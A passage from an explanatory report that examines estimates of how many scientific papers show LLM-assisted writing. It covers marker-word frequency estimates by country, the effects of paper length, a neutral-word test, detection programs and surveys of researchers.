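| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% | 2 points |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% | 2 points |
| Taiwan | 77% | 96% | 80% | 4 points |
| Iran | 68% | 94% | 78% | 3 points |
| Spain | 86% | 97% | 70% | 7 points |
| India | 86% | 96% | 69% | 5 points |
| Switzerland | 90% | 97% | 67% | 7 points |
| Turkey | 64% | 90% | 67% | 5 points |
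| Brazil | 82% | 94% | 63% | 4 points |
| Italy | 85% | 95% | 61% | 5 points |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% | 4 points |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% | 4 points |
| Netherlands | 86% | 95% | 49% | 5 points |
| Poland | 83% | 94% | 48% | 8 points |
| Sweden | 87% | 93% | 47% | 11 points |
| Canada | 92% | 96% | 46% | 14 points |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% | 5 points |
| France | 88% | 93% | 33% | 11 points |
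| Australia | 91% | 95% | 31% | 11 points |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% | 7 points |

The team used the same set of marker words for every country so that the frequencies for, say, China and the United States could be compared. They made this set smaller than the best one for the whole collection. With the larger set, some countries would have had so few papers without marker words, even without LLMs, that the standard errors would have been very large.

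The smaller set misses more LLM-assisted papers, so the country values are comparable to its 68% for all papers from 2025, not to the 77% in the first table. Holzwarth and colleagues advise treating some country values as lower bounds. The underestimate is largest in countries where authors already used the words often. If 2% of LLM-assisted papers in every country contained none of the 251 words, the British share would rise from 28% to about 39%, and the South Korean share from 85% to about 92%.

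Heavy use of the marker words before LLMs also makes the estimates less precise. An error of one percentage point in the expected frequency moves the Canadian estimate by about seven points, but the South Korean one by only about half a point. Two standard errors either way give a range of 18% to 74% for Canada, which is too wide to rank it among the 20 countries. The order of South Korea, China and Taiwan is also uncertain because their estimates are so close. The standard errors are far too small to explain the gap between these three and the United Kingdom or the United States.

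### How the countries converged

In 2022, the share of papers with at least one of the 251 words ranged from 64% in Turkey to 93% in the United States. By 2025, it ranged from 86% in Japan to 97% in China, Spain, Switzerland and the United States. The share rose from 92% to 96% in mainly English-speaking countries and from 79% to 95% in all others, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 13 points to one.

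Some convergence was unavoidable, since a country that starts at 93% can't gain more than seven points. In China, convergence had also begun before LLMs. Calculated from the rounded figures, the pre-LLM trend alone would have taken China from 75% in 2022 to about 83% in 2025, and those eight points are roughly a third of its actual rise. Across all countries outside the English-speaking group, the trend accounts for only about three of the 16 points.

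*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) reached a similar result without counting marker words. It analysed 5.6 million papers from non-English-speaking countries, published from 2021 to 2024, and found that the AI-assisted ones had moved closer to American scientific writing than the others had. But *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) used its own measures of vocabulary and sentence structure and found that the writing of native and non-native speakers diverged after ChatGPT's release. Authors around the world may therefore have come to favour the same words without writing more alike in other ways.

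### Why the estimates differ between countries

The simplest explanation is that people who write in a second language use LLMs more. Kobak considers the result unsurprising, because researchers who aren't native English speakers often use LLMs to translate their text or correct its grammar. Lin and Zhu (2025), cited in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), also found much more LLM-assisted writing among non-native speakers. The pattern goes back at least to 2024 abstracts, where Kobak and colleagues found frequency gaps of about 20 points in China, South Korea and Taiwan and about 5 points in the United Kingdom and Australia.

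Alternatively, the same study suggested, native speakers may use LLMs just as often but delete more of the telltale words. The country figures allow a rough check. If the true British share were 85%, like the South Korean estimate, about 5% of British LLM-assisted papers would have to contain none of the 251 marker words. That is almost as high as the figure for papers written without an LLM, about 7%.

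Very light use could produce that result. In the Korean experiment described earlier, LLM polishing often barely changed the number of abstracts with a marker word. But nearly all British users would have to polish only lightly or edit the output carefully, in papers thousands of words long. It seems more likely that editing explains part of the difference and that non-native speakers also use LLMs more.

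Language can't be the whole explanation either. English is a foreign language for most authors in both Japan and South Korea, and papers from both countries contained relatively few marker words in 2022, yet the estimates are 55% for Japan and 85% for South Korea. The estimates for Spain and France differ by 37 percentage points, nearly three times the standard error of that difference.

Some of the variation may come from how quickly journals publish. Kobak and colleagues pointed out that papers in computational fields and in journals with fast review reach readers sooner, so they reflect more recent writing habits. With LLM use rising by 25 percentage points a year, a six-month difference in time to publication would create a gap of about 12 points between two countries whose authors used LLMs equally.

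### What the 89% means

*Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, a newsletter article (Monnerat, 2026), quotes the headline of Nature's report on the preprint: "Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help". "AI help" is a fair description, since it covers everything from a corrected comma to a complete draft. "Signs", which Holzwarth and colleagues also use in their title, is more misleading because it suggests that somebody checked the papers one by one and found traces of an LLM in nine out of ten.

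A marker word in a single paper is almost no evidence of LLM use, so an editor could not accuse an author on that basis. If the British estimate is correct, finding one of the 251 words in a British paper from 2025 raises the probability that it is LLM-assisted from 28% to 29%.

The headline also leaves out that the figure is for a single month and for open-access papers only.

Other outlets made stronger claims. Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in the headline of *9 из 10 научных биомедицинских статей к концу 2025 года написаны*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, that nine in ten papers were written "with the participation of AI". That is accurate if participation includes proofreading, but many readers will picture a co-author. The Austrian news agency pressetext, in *KI-Bots schreiben in Forschung fast immer mit*, called the papers "befallen", a German word for infested or diseased,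 and captioned its photograph with the claim that authors' own contribution to scientific texts is shrinking. Holzwarth and colleagues didn't measure that contribution, which could be close to 100% in a paper that counts as LLM-assisted.

Searching for passages written by an LLM gives a much lower estimate. Richard She of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore ran a detection program on thousands of biomedical papers. It classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of those from 2025, according to NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026). This is consistent with the 77% estimate for the same year if most authors use LLMs mainly to edit their own writing.

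The Japanese article *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, on a website for biomedical researchers, explains that the 89% doesn't mean AI wrote entire papers. It also says the change from 13.5% to 89% shouldn't be read as growth, because the older figure was estimated from abstracts using a different method.

Andrew Gray told reporters that journals struggle to filter out poor LLM-written papers because edited and machine-written text look so alike. Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto, who has also studied the spread of LLMs in journal articles, takes the result as a sign that there is no going back. Siler wants future research to examine how people use these tools as well as who uses them. Holzwarth is more worried about authors who leave all the writing to an LLM, because she considers working out how to put an idea into words an essential part of doing research.

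The 89% also doesn't measure misconduct. Most journals ask authors to disclose the use of AI, according to Physics World, though few authors do. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Abrishami reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge the use of an LLM. An author who conceals LLM use may be breaking a journal's rules, depending on whether those rules cover language editing, but Holzwarth and colleagues counted words without checking for disclosures. Monnerat recommends that authors state which sections an LLM edited and whether it generated any new text, neither of which can be determined from marker words.

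## Paper length and the test on neutral words

Holzwarth and colleagues record only whether a marker word occurs in a paper, so a longer paper is more likely to be counted. If a word is used once in every 10,000 words on average, and its occurrences are independent, it will appear in about 39% of 5,000-word papers and 63% of 10,000-word papers, even though the rate of use is the same. If papers have grown longer since 2022, part of the 89% could be due to their length.

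### How extra length imitates LLM use

Let *h* be the expected marker-free share, and suppose papers turn out longer than the trend predicts by a proportion *g*. If marker words are spread evenly and independently through the text, the marker-free share falls from *h* to *h* to the power of 1 + *g*. With no LLM use at all, the estimator then returns

apparent LLM usage share = 1 − h^(1 + g) / h = 1 − h^g

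When the expected frequency is 0.90, the expected marker-free share, *h*, is 0.10. If papers are 10% longer than predicted, the marker-free share falls to 0.10^1.1, or 0.079. The frequency rises by only two points, from 90% to 92%, but the marker-free share is 21% lower than expected, so the estimator gives an estimate of 21% for the share of papers written with LLM help.

The error grows with the expected frequency. It is smaller when some authors use many marker words and others use few, because extra length adds little for authors who rarely use them. The table gives the apparent LLM usage share when papers are 10% longer than predicted. "Clustered" again means that the number of marker words per paper follows a geometric distribution.

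| Expected frequency | Words spread evenly | Words clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5% |
| 84% | 17% | 8% |
| 90% | 21% | 8% |
| 95% | 26% | 9% |
| 99% | 37% | 9% |

Growth in paper length creates a false signal only if it exceeds the earlier trend. Steady growth also raised word frequencies from 2018 to 2022, and the fitted line continues that rise. For example, if papers grow each year by 2% of their 2020 length and 10% were marker-free in 2020, the estimator returns about −3% for 2025, so the growth does not inflate the estimate.

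### Did biomedical papers outgrow the trend?

Papers do seem to have become longer. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, measured 109,393 research articles in *PLoS ONE*, the third-largest journal in Holzwarth's collection. Average length changed little from 2019 to 2022, jumped in 2023, rose again in 2024 and then levelled off. Between 2022 and 2025, articles in medicine and health grew by 13.6% and those in biology and life sciences by 7.2%. The measured lengths include reference lists, but the number of references rose by only about 4%. A trend line fitted to the years up to 2022 would account for little of this growth.

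*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* found a similar acceleration in the growth of paper length across PMC. Health-science papers grew by 137 words a year up to 2022 and by 331 a year afterwards. By 2025 they were about 580 words above the old trend, or roughly 8% of a 7,000-word paper. In the life sciences, growth rose from 230 to 539 words a year, but the change did not meet the study's strict significance threshold. The study counted all the text in each PDF, including references and standard statements about licences and author contributions. Holzwarth and colleagues use only the four main sections, which may have grown less.

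If those sections were 10% longer than the trend predicts, the table suggests an apparent share of 8% to 17% for the fixed set of 251 words.

Longer papers make the estimate too high only if paper length would have grown faster even without LLMs. The expected frequency should describe a world without LLMs, so if authors write more because an LLM drafts text for them, the additional marker words are a real effect of LLM use.

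The evidence on whether LLMs made papers longer is mixed. The jump in *PLoS ONE* came as ChatGPT spread, and it was larger where LLM use seems to be higher. Articles grew by 8.9% when the first author worked outside the mainly English-speaking countries and by 5.3% otherwise. But *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found slightly less LLM use in longer computer science papers. In September 2024, LLMs had modified an estimated 19.3% of sentences in the abstracts of papers above 5,000 words, compared with 22.0% for shorter ones. Computer science conferences limit the number of pages, so this result may not hold for medical journals.

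Length is unlikely to explain most of the rise in the estimates, because articles in *PLoS ONE* did not get longer between 2024 and 2025, within statistical error, while the estimated LLM usage share rose from 52% to 77%. The 2023 estimate of 19% is more doubtful. If papers that year would have been 4% longer than predicted even without LLMs, and the trend implied that 5% would be marker-free, the estimate would drop to about 9%.

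### Counting words per length of text

Saad and Ting designed their study of astronomy papers so that length alone wouldn't look like LLM use. They counted 38 marker words, including "delve", "pivotal" and "comprehensive", in each of 207,111 papers posted between January 2015 and June 2026. They then compared the count with the length of the text, expecting a paper twice as long to contain twice as many marker words.

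Like Holzwarth and colleagues, they treat the papers as a mixture of two groups:

- expected count in an unassisted paper = length × background rate
- expected count in an assisted paper = length × background rate × excess

The background rate comes from papers posted before 2020 and varies by branch of astronomy. The excess is harder to measure, because a given rise in marker words could come from many papers with a slight excess or a few with a large one. To separate these cases, Saad and Ting searched full texts for statements in which authors disclosed using an LLM for writing or editing, taking care to exclude mentions of the Gemini telescopes and colleagues named Claude. The model uses 392 papers with such disclosures. In these papers, marker words appear at 2.6 to 6.8 times their background rates, but neutral words such as "galaxy" appear at only 1.05 to 1.2 times theirs.

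Simple arithmetic approximates this calibration. By 2025, marker words were 2.6 times as common per word of text as in 2015 to 2019, an increase equal to 1.6 times that background rate. If each assisted paper uses them at about 3.6 times the background rate, an increase equal to 2.6 times that rate, then about 61% of papers (1.6/2.6) are assisted. The full model gives a lower figure because it allows for the slow rise of these words before 2020.

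Saad and Ting used three baselines because it is unknown how much the marker words would have kept rising without LLMs. Continuing the earlier trend gives the lowest estimate for 2025, 54% (95% interval 46% to 62%). Freezing the background at its 2020 level gives the highest, 80%. The third baseline follows the drift of the neutral words. Their main estimate uses the most cautious baseline, which puts the share at 20% in 2024 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Only 0.81% of the papers from 2025 disclosed LLM use, or about one for every 66 estimated to be LLM-assisted.

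The model also lets the excess change over time, which is how it captured the drop described earlier, from 3.5 to 1.5 times the background. If the excess were assumed to be constant, this drop would look like a decline in LLM use.

The weak point of this approach is its reliance on authors who disclose their LLM use. The 2025 estimate rises by 22 points if they use marker words twice as heavily as LLM users who don't disclose, and falls by 4 points if they use them half as heavily.

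Saad and Ting ran most of their robustness checks with a faster approximation, which gives 67% for the main model instead of 54%, so only the shifts from 67% are meaningful. Holding the excess constant gives 56%, a drop of 11 points, although the preprint compares it with 54% and still calls it a decrease. Freezing the background as well gives 61%. Recording only whether a marker word appears, as Holzwarth and colleagues do, gives 47%, and Saad and Ting found that this simplification had the largest effect. A list of 34 words chosen from astronomy papers gives 80% with the same approximation, so the 38 borrowed words probably miss some LLM use.

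### "Galaxy" as a sign of LLM use

Saad and Ting also ran Holzwarth's estimator on their astronomy papers. For 2025 it gave 47% with the 38 marker words. They then tried ten words that LLMs would not be expected to overuse: "galaxy", "measured", "observed", "obtained", "presented", "redshift", "sample", "spectra", "stellar" and "temperature". The estimate for these words should have been zero, but it was 51%. Fifteen ordinary qualifying words, such as "considerable" and "typical", gave a similar result.

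In these papers, estimated LLM use was as high with the neutral words "temperature" and "stellar" as with the marker words "delve" and "pivotal", so the 47% estimate is not evidence of LLM use.

Saad and Ting attribute the failure to paper length. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and counting words relative to text length removes most of the neutral words' apparent rise. But a fitted line already accounts for steady growth, so the total increase over ten years can't explain the 51% by itself. By the formula above, to produce the 51%, papers would have to be about 15% longer than the trend predicts if 1% of them were expected to lack all ten words, and about 31% longer if 10% were.

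*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* casts doubt on such an acceleration. It found that physics papers on arXiv, including those in astronomy, grew by about 306 words a year up to 2022 and hardly at all afterwards. If astronomy followed the same course, length should have pushed the estimate below zero.

The choice of baseline years could resolve the contradiction. Physics papers grew much longer during the pandemic. If Saad and Ting fitted the line only to years before 2020, as they did for their own model, that growth would fall outside the baseline and look like LLM use. They don't state which years they used for this test.

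A second possible cause is that hardly any astronomy paper avoids all ten words. If the line predicts that 0.4% of papers will avoid them and only 0.2% do, the estimator returns 50%. Holzwarth's limits on the expected frequency and the standard error help prevent such results, but Saad and Ting report neither the frequencies behind their 51% nor whether they applied the limits.

Their own model also has trouble with neutral words. Without the papers that disclose LLM use, it assigned 57% of papers to an assisted group based on words such as "galaxy" and "redshift". With those papers included, the model can't determine a share from neutral words, because disclosing authors use them at nearly the normal rate. That is safer than a confident estimate of 51%, though the model still doesn't estimate the share as zero.

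### Does the failure carry over to biomedicine?

The 51% figure doesn't apply directly to Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate, because the size of a false signal depends on how much longer the papers became and how common the chosen words are. They use different words and papers, so their false signal may be smaller than the one Saad and Ting found, or conceivably larger. They report no neutral-word test in their preprint, and they don't appear to have published a reply or a revised version that includes one.

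Anyone could run the test with their published code. The neutral words should be about as common as the marker words, and the sets should grow through the same thresholds, so that the expected frequencies match. Even then, the right answer might not be exactly zero, because if LLMs make papers longer, neutral words will appear in more papers. LLMs can also make some words less common. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* found 199 words whose use declined significantly after 2022, including "good" and "show".

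The journal editor who blogs as telescoper asked for another control that compares two periods before LLMs, such as 2006 to 2010 and 2011 to 2015. This would complement the neutral-word test, which can reveal the effect of paper length but not a change in how often humans use the marker words.

Korean abstracts offer indirect evidence that the estimator can give high results even when texts barely get longer. In samples from *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, abstracts averaged 682 characters in 2019 and 693 in 2026, yet Holzwarth's estimator gave 72.1% for 2026. The study also repeated its own calculation with density-normalised word frequencies, and suggests that cautious readers reduce its lower bound for 2026 by 14%.

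### What a false signal would do to the 89%

Suppose the estimator returned 51% for neutral words in biomedical papers, and the same error affected the marker words. The estimate is one minus a ratio of marker-free shares, so the correction has to be made in the ratio. Subtracting 51 from 89 would wrongly suggest that only 38% of papers were LLM-assisted.

A false signal of 51% means that, without LLMs, the marker-free share would have been about half of what the line predicts. As calculated earlier, that lowers the 89% only to 78%. In general,

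corrected estimate = 1 − (1 − original estimate) / (1 − false signal)

The same false signal does far more damage to the lower estimates for earlier years:

| Papers dated | Original estimate | With a 10% false signal | With a 25% false signal | With a 51% false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% | 10% | below zero | below zero |
| 2024 | 52% | 47% | 36% | 2% |
| 2025 | 77% | 74% | 69% | 53% |
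| December 2025 | 89% | 88% | 85% | 78% |

LLM use can't be negative, so the results below zero mean that the false signal in 2023 was at most 19%, or 29% if we add two standard errors, unless some other error was pulling that year's estimate down. A false signal of 51% in 2025 would therefore have had to develop mostly after 2023, but the largest jump in the length of *PLoS ONE* articles came in 2023.

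### Passages of equal length

Holzwarth and colleagues made one comparison that controls for length. They cut a randomly placed 255-word passage, or *crop*, from each text and ran the estimator on the crops. They left shorter texts whole. They chose 255 words because that was the median abstract length in the data they first explored.

| Source of the passage | Estimated LLM usage share, December 2025 |
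|---|---|
| Discussion | 68% |
| Abstract | 67% |
| Introduction | 59% |
| Results | 46% |
| Methods | 32% |
| Anywhere in the full paper, without the abstract | 40% |

Cropping keeps differences in length from giving Results sections more chances to contain a marker word than Introductions, or 2025 papers more chances than 2019 papers. It controls for length almost perfectly in Discussions, because about 95% of them have at least 510 words, enough for a full passage. It works less well for abstracts, about half of which are shorter than 255 words, but cropping hardly changes their estimate.

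The Discussion figure matters most for the 89% because it gives a lower bound of 68%. The share of papers with LLM-assisted writing can't be lower than the share of passages from one of their sections. Longer papers can't explain that figure, because the passages have the same length in every year. The true share of papers should be higher, since an LLM may have edited text elsewhere in the paper. Like all the estimates, this lower bound depends on the forecast of human word use. Cropping can't correct for people who have adopted LLM vocabulary, or for the extra weight that the estimator gives to authors who used few marker words before.

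With the length effect removed, the evidence from December 2025 still suggests that a clear majority of papers show LLM-assisted writing. The range between 68% and 89% is less certain, because the estimate there needs the full text and is subject to the problem that Saad and Ting raised.

The 40% estimate for full papers describes passages, so it is compatible with the 89% estimate for papers. When an LLM has edited only the Discussion, most random passages from the paper contain none of its work. A paper of median length holds about 20 passages. If LLM-assisted passages were spread randomly through the literature, with a 40% chance for each, practically every paper would contain at least one. The 89% estimate therefore implies that LLM-assisted passages are concentrated in some papers and largely absent from others.

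If the estimates of 40% of passages and 89% of papers are taken at face value, about 45% of the passages in an average LLM-assisted paper show signs of LLM use. The real proportion of edited passages is probably higher, because an LLM can often edit a 255-word passage without adding a marker word.

The section figures suggest the same. Their average, weighted by each section's median length, is about 49%, nine points higher than the estimate for passages from anywhere in the paper. Part of the difference probably arises because the estimator gives most weight to passages that would rarely contain a marker word without an LLM. If those passages come mainly from Methods sections, where estimated LLM use is lowest, they lower the overall estimate.

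Neither figure is the proportion of text that LLMs wrote, since a single edited sentence is enough for a passage to count.

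## Other measurements of LLM use in papers

Most other researchers have arrived at lower figures than Holzwarth and colleagues, who estimated 52% of papers for 2024 and 77% for 2025. The lower estimates run from 12% to 36% for 2024 and from 12% to 57% for 2025. But researchers count different things: papers with unusual vocabulary, sentences, passages of several hundred words, or authors who say they used an LLM.

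### Frequency gaps in full texts

Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched Dimensions, a database that covers journals in all fields, for eight marker words such as "crucial", "pivotal" and "valuable". He counted the articles that contained at least two of them. He calculated the expected number for 2024 by assuming that the fastest annual growth from 2017 to 2022, 11.5%, continued for two more years, which gave 848,699 articles. He found 1,580,170, and the surplus equals 12.2% of all articles from that year.

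As Holzwarth and colleagues point out, the surplus is too low because it is the difference between the observed and expected shares of papers with marker words. But dividing it by the expected share of papers without marker words would raise it only to about 14%.

Dimensions is probably a bigger source of error, because it doesn't have searchable full text for every article. Gray found "these" in almost 60% of articles from 2023. A full-length English paper almost always contains that word, so up to 40% of the records may have no searchable English full text. Excluding them would make the gap about 20% and the corrected bound about 27%.

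That is only half of the 52% that Holzwarth and colleagues estimate for 2024. Gray's wider range of subjects doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the share of biomedical and clinical papers with two of the words rose by 30% in 2023 and another 62% in 2024, roughly in line with the total. Gray's short word list is a better explanation. For 52% to be right, a little over a third of LLM-assisted papers would have to contain fewer than two of the eight words, which is plausible if many authors use an LLM only for light editing. When Gray ran the same search on titles and abstracts alone, the surplus was just 1.4%.

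Gray also ran a neutral-word test with "red", "blue" and "yellow". The surplus was 0.6% for articles with at least one of these words and −0.1% for articles with at least two. Even after the division, the false signal would be below 1%. This test is easier to pass than Saad and Ting's test on astronomy papers, because only about a quarter of articles contain a colour word and Gray's forecast already allows for the fastest earlier growth. Still, the result is some evidence that longer texts didn't produce his 12%.

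In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall reported that the share of PMC papers with "underscore" or a variant of it rose from 3.6% in 2022 to about 20% in 2024. This frequency gap of 16% is the highest in the literature for 2024, but they didn't present it as an estimate of overall LLM use.

We can make a rough estimate from their other counts, though. In 2024, 59% of PMC papers with "delve" also contained "underscore". Most papers with "delve" that year were probably LLM-assisted, so we can use 59% as p_LLM in the mixture equation, which gives an LLM usage share of about 29%. Papers that kept "delve" presumably contain more unedited LLM prose than other assisted papers, so the real p_LLM is likely lower and the share higher.

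### Overlapping rates of marker words

In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Kyle Siler, the Toronto researcher who commented on the 89%, measured how densely papers use marker words. He analysed the full texts of 7.3 million articles that Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS published from 2020 to 2025, and scored each on its rate of 228 words whose use had risen sharply after 2022. He estimated that LLMs influenced 12% of articles in 2023 and 57% in 2025, and Holzwarth and colleagues list 36% for 2024.

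By their account, the method compares the distribution of these rates before and after 2022. Wherever articles with a given rate have become more common, the excess counts towards the estimate. Later articles are a mixture of human-written and LLM-assisted ones, and the human part matches the earlier distribution, so

estimated share = β × (1 − overlap)

Some human authors use marker words often and some LLM-assisted articles contain few of them, so the rates of the two groups overlap. The estimate would equal the true share only if there were no overlap, so Holzwarth and colleagues conclude that 57% is too low.

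If their own 77% also held for Siler's articles, the overlap would be about 26%. It would be 31% for 2024 and 37% for 2023, although the 2023 figure is very uncertain because that year's standard error is large. The two series have therefore risen almost together, as we would expect if both measure the same thing and Siler's method misses a fairly stable share of it.

The agreement matters because Siler's rates are per 1,000 words, so an article doesn't score higher just for being longer. But human authors who have adopted LLM vocabulary would raise Siler's result as well as the 89% estimate. The mix of publishers may also raise Siler's result, since MDPI's journals had an unusually large frequency gap in 2024.

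### Fitting a mixture to sample texts

Some researchers estimate p_LLM by having an LLM write sample texts. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* for 1,121,912 papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and 15 Nature journals, dated January 2020 to September 2024. They counted how often words occur in the LLM samples and in human-written papers from 2020, then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched each month's papers.

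The result is the share of sentences that an LLM substantially modified. It excludes spelling and grammar corrections, which Holzwarth and colleagues count as LLM assistance. In September 2024, the share was 22.5% for computer science abstracts, the highest of any field, and 8.9% for abstracts in the Nature journals.

The same share of LLM-modified sentences can correspond to very different shares of papers. Suppose every abstract has eight sentences, and 22.5% of all sentences are modified. If some abstracts were completely rewritten and the others were unchanged, 22.5% of abstracts would contain modified sentences. If the modified sentences were scattered at random, 87% of abstracts would contain at least one.

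Liang and colleagues tested their method on 3,000 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, with LLM text mixed in at known shares of up to 25%. The error stayed below 3.5 percentage points. For real papers from November 2022, where the true share is close to zero, the method estimated 2.4% for computer science and 3.4% for the Nature journals. These checks show that the fitting works, but not whether the samples of LLM text resemble what scientists produce with an LLM.

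Liang and colleagues estimated LLM use in computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 18% in an earlier version of their study, while Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta estimated it at 35%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models.

The estimate is higher when the LLM-written samples contain fewer marker words. For the Korean verb for "suggest", samples from two LLMs gave estimates of 74% and 45%. Liang and colleagues modelled substantial rewriting, such as turning an outline into prose. Light editing leaves fewer marker words, so their method counts a lightly edited sentence as only a fraction of a substantially rewritten one.

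The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because Gray describes the 35% as a share of abstracts, while the 18% is a share of sentences. Both could be right if LLMs modified about half the sentences in an average LLM-assisted abstract.

### Detection programs

A detection program classifies each text separately, so it can identify particular papers as LLM-assisted, which word counts can't do, but it can also misclassify them. Holzwarth and colleagues list studies in which such programs found LLM writing in 4% to 13% of texts from late 2022 and 2023. In one of these studies, two programs gave 7% and 4% for the same set of preprints. A third reported so much LLM use before 2022 that Holzwarth and colleagues left its results out of their comparison.

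Another study classed 10% of papers from December 2022 to February 2023 as probably written with ChatGPT's help. Authors had already finished most papers from that period when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so much of the 10% is probably false positives.

Newer detection programs do better. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, by Richard She, used Pangram, a commercial program built on a neural network. Pangram divides a paper into overlapping windows of several hundred words and gives each a probability of being AI-written. The study covered papers from 13 biomedical journals, including *Nature*, *Cell*, *eLife* and *Nature Communications*, and left out the Methods sections, figure legends and references. Pangram classed at least one window as AI-written in 12.4% of the 5,077 papers from 2025, which is the figure mentioned earlier. Six papers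 appeared to be entirely AI-generated.

False alarms can't explain much of this. Pangram classed all 1,000 papers in a sample from 2021 as human-written, and no window in them scored above 50%, so its true false alarm rate is unlikely to exceed 0.3%. At that rate, about 15 of the roughly 630 papers that Pangram flagged would be false alarms.

To find out how much AI text Pangram misses, Richard She took ten papers from 2021, deleted the abstract, Introduction or Discussion, and had LLMs write a replacement from the rest of the paper. Pangram classed every replacement written by three of the models as fully AI-generated. With ChatGPT 5.1, which was then new, it did so for seven of the ten abstracts, eight of the Introductions and nine of the Discussions. It still flagged most of the windows in the longer sections that it didn't class as fully AI-generated.

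The LLMs wrote all of these test passages from scratch. The study did not test Pangram on paragraphs that an author wrote and an LLM improved, so its error rate for edited text is unknown. Results for earlier years suggest that the rate is high, because studies of vocabulary found LLM use that Pangram missed. Pangram found hardly any AI text in papers from 2022 to 2024, yet Kobak and colleagues measured a frequency gap of 7 points in 2024 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and Liang and colleagues found that LLMs had modified about 9% of sentences in the Nature journals by September 2024.

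### How much of the gap is edited text?

One possible cause of the difference between 12.4% and 77% is that the journals in Richard She's sample are more selective than PMC as a whole. The frequency gap for 2024 was about twice as large in PubMed as in the three most prestigious journals, so a sample of ordinary journals might give about 25% instead of 12.4%.

The omission of Methods sections explains little of the difference between the estimates, because Richard She's sample includes Discussions, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 68% for Discussions alone in 2025.

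The mix of countries can't explain much either, because the gap is also large within single countries:

| Country | Papers with an AI-written passage, 2025 (Pangram) | LLM usage share, 2025 (251 marker words) | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 32% | 85% | 38% |
| China | 26% | 82% | 32% |
| United States | 7.4% | 39% | 19% |

(Richard She assigned papers to countries by their senior author, and Holzwarth and colleagues by their first author.)

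About 50 of the 65 points between the two figures therefore remain after a rough allowance for journals. Edited text is the most likely reason for most of this gap. An LLM that rewrites three sentences can leave a marker word behind, but those sentences are a small part of a window of several hundred words. She also found more papers with intermediate scores in 2025 than before, and thinks their authors had rewritten AI drafts. The rest of the gap could come from errors in the 77%, such as the effects of paper length, but these data can't separate the two explanations.

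The table's last column suggests that authors in South Korea and China use LLMs more heavily as well as more often. Translation may be part of the reason. If an author drafts a paper in Korean and has an LLM translate it, the published text is LLM-produced even though the content is the author's own.

Detection gives higher figures for texts that are edited less. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI*, looked for AI-generated writing in nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science and engineering. They found none before 2023 and some in 29% of dissertations from 2026. Dissertations are also much longer than papers, so they have more passages that could be flagged.

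The table below sets the main text-based measurements side by side.

| Method | Source | Corpus | Period | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency gap, two of eight words | Gray | Articles in Dimensions, all fields | 2024 | 12% of papers | Too low |
| Frequency gap, "underscore" | Kousha and Thelwall | PMC full texts | 2024 | 16% of papers | Too low |
| Overlap of marker-word rates | Siler | Full texts from four publishers | 2025 | 57% of papers | Too low, unless human style has changed |
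| Mixture with LLM samples | Geng and Trotta | Computer science abstracts | January 2024 | 35% of abstracts | Either way, depending on the samples |
| Mixture with LLM samples | Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences | Too low for light editing |
| Detection program | She | 13 biomedical journals | 2025 | 12.4% of papers | Too low for edited text |
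| Corrected bound | Holzwarth and colleagues | PMC full texts | 2025 | 77% of papers | Either way |

### Surveys

Researchers can also ask scientists whether they use LLMs. Holzwarth and colleagues consider their estimates consistent with such surveys, especially one that the publisher Wiley ran in July and August 2025. Over 70% of its respondents said they used LLMs for writing assistance. (Wang gives 71% for what appears to be the same survey.) The next table shows a selection from Holzwarth and colleagues' list of surveys, which also includes a large one by the journal *Nature*.

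| Date of survey | Who answered | Use they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | 2,165 authors of papers in PubMed | Writing or editing manuscripts | 22% |
| November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers listed in Semantic Scholar | Fixing grammar or rephrasing | 50% |
| March–April 2024 | 1,043 researchers (Wiley) | Proofreading and editing | 38% |
| March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers (*Nature*) | Editing their paper | 28% |
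| March–May 2024 | The same 5,229 researchers | Writing the first draft | 8% |
| April–June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | Revision and editing | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | 341 to 557 people in academia, healthcare and other fields (Wiley) | Writing assistance, such as copyediting or translation | Over 70% |

Survey answers for the first half of 2024 range from 8% to 50%, so almost any estimate for that year would be consistent with some survey. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the survey of 816 researchers, 43% had used an LLM for at least one direct writing task, such as drafting or summarising text, but Gray reports that only 9% did so frequently or very frequently.

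The 2025 Wiley survey is the closest in time to the papers behind the 89%, but it is also one of the smaller surveys. With 341 answers, its sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way. Who chose to answer matters more, because people interested in AI may be more likely to complete a questionnaire about it, which would make the figure too high. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that the figure could also be too low, since some people may not admit to using an LLM.

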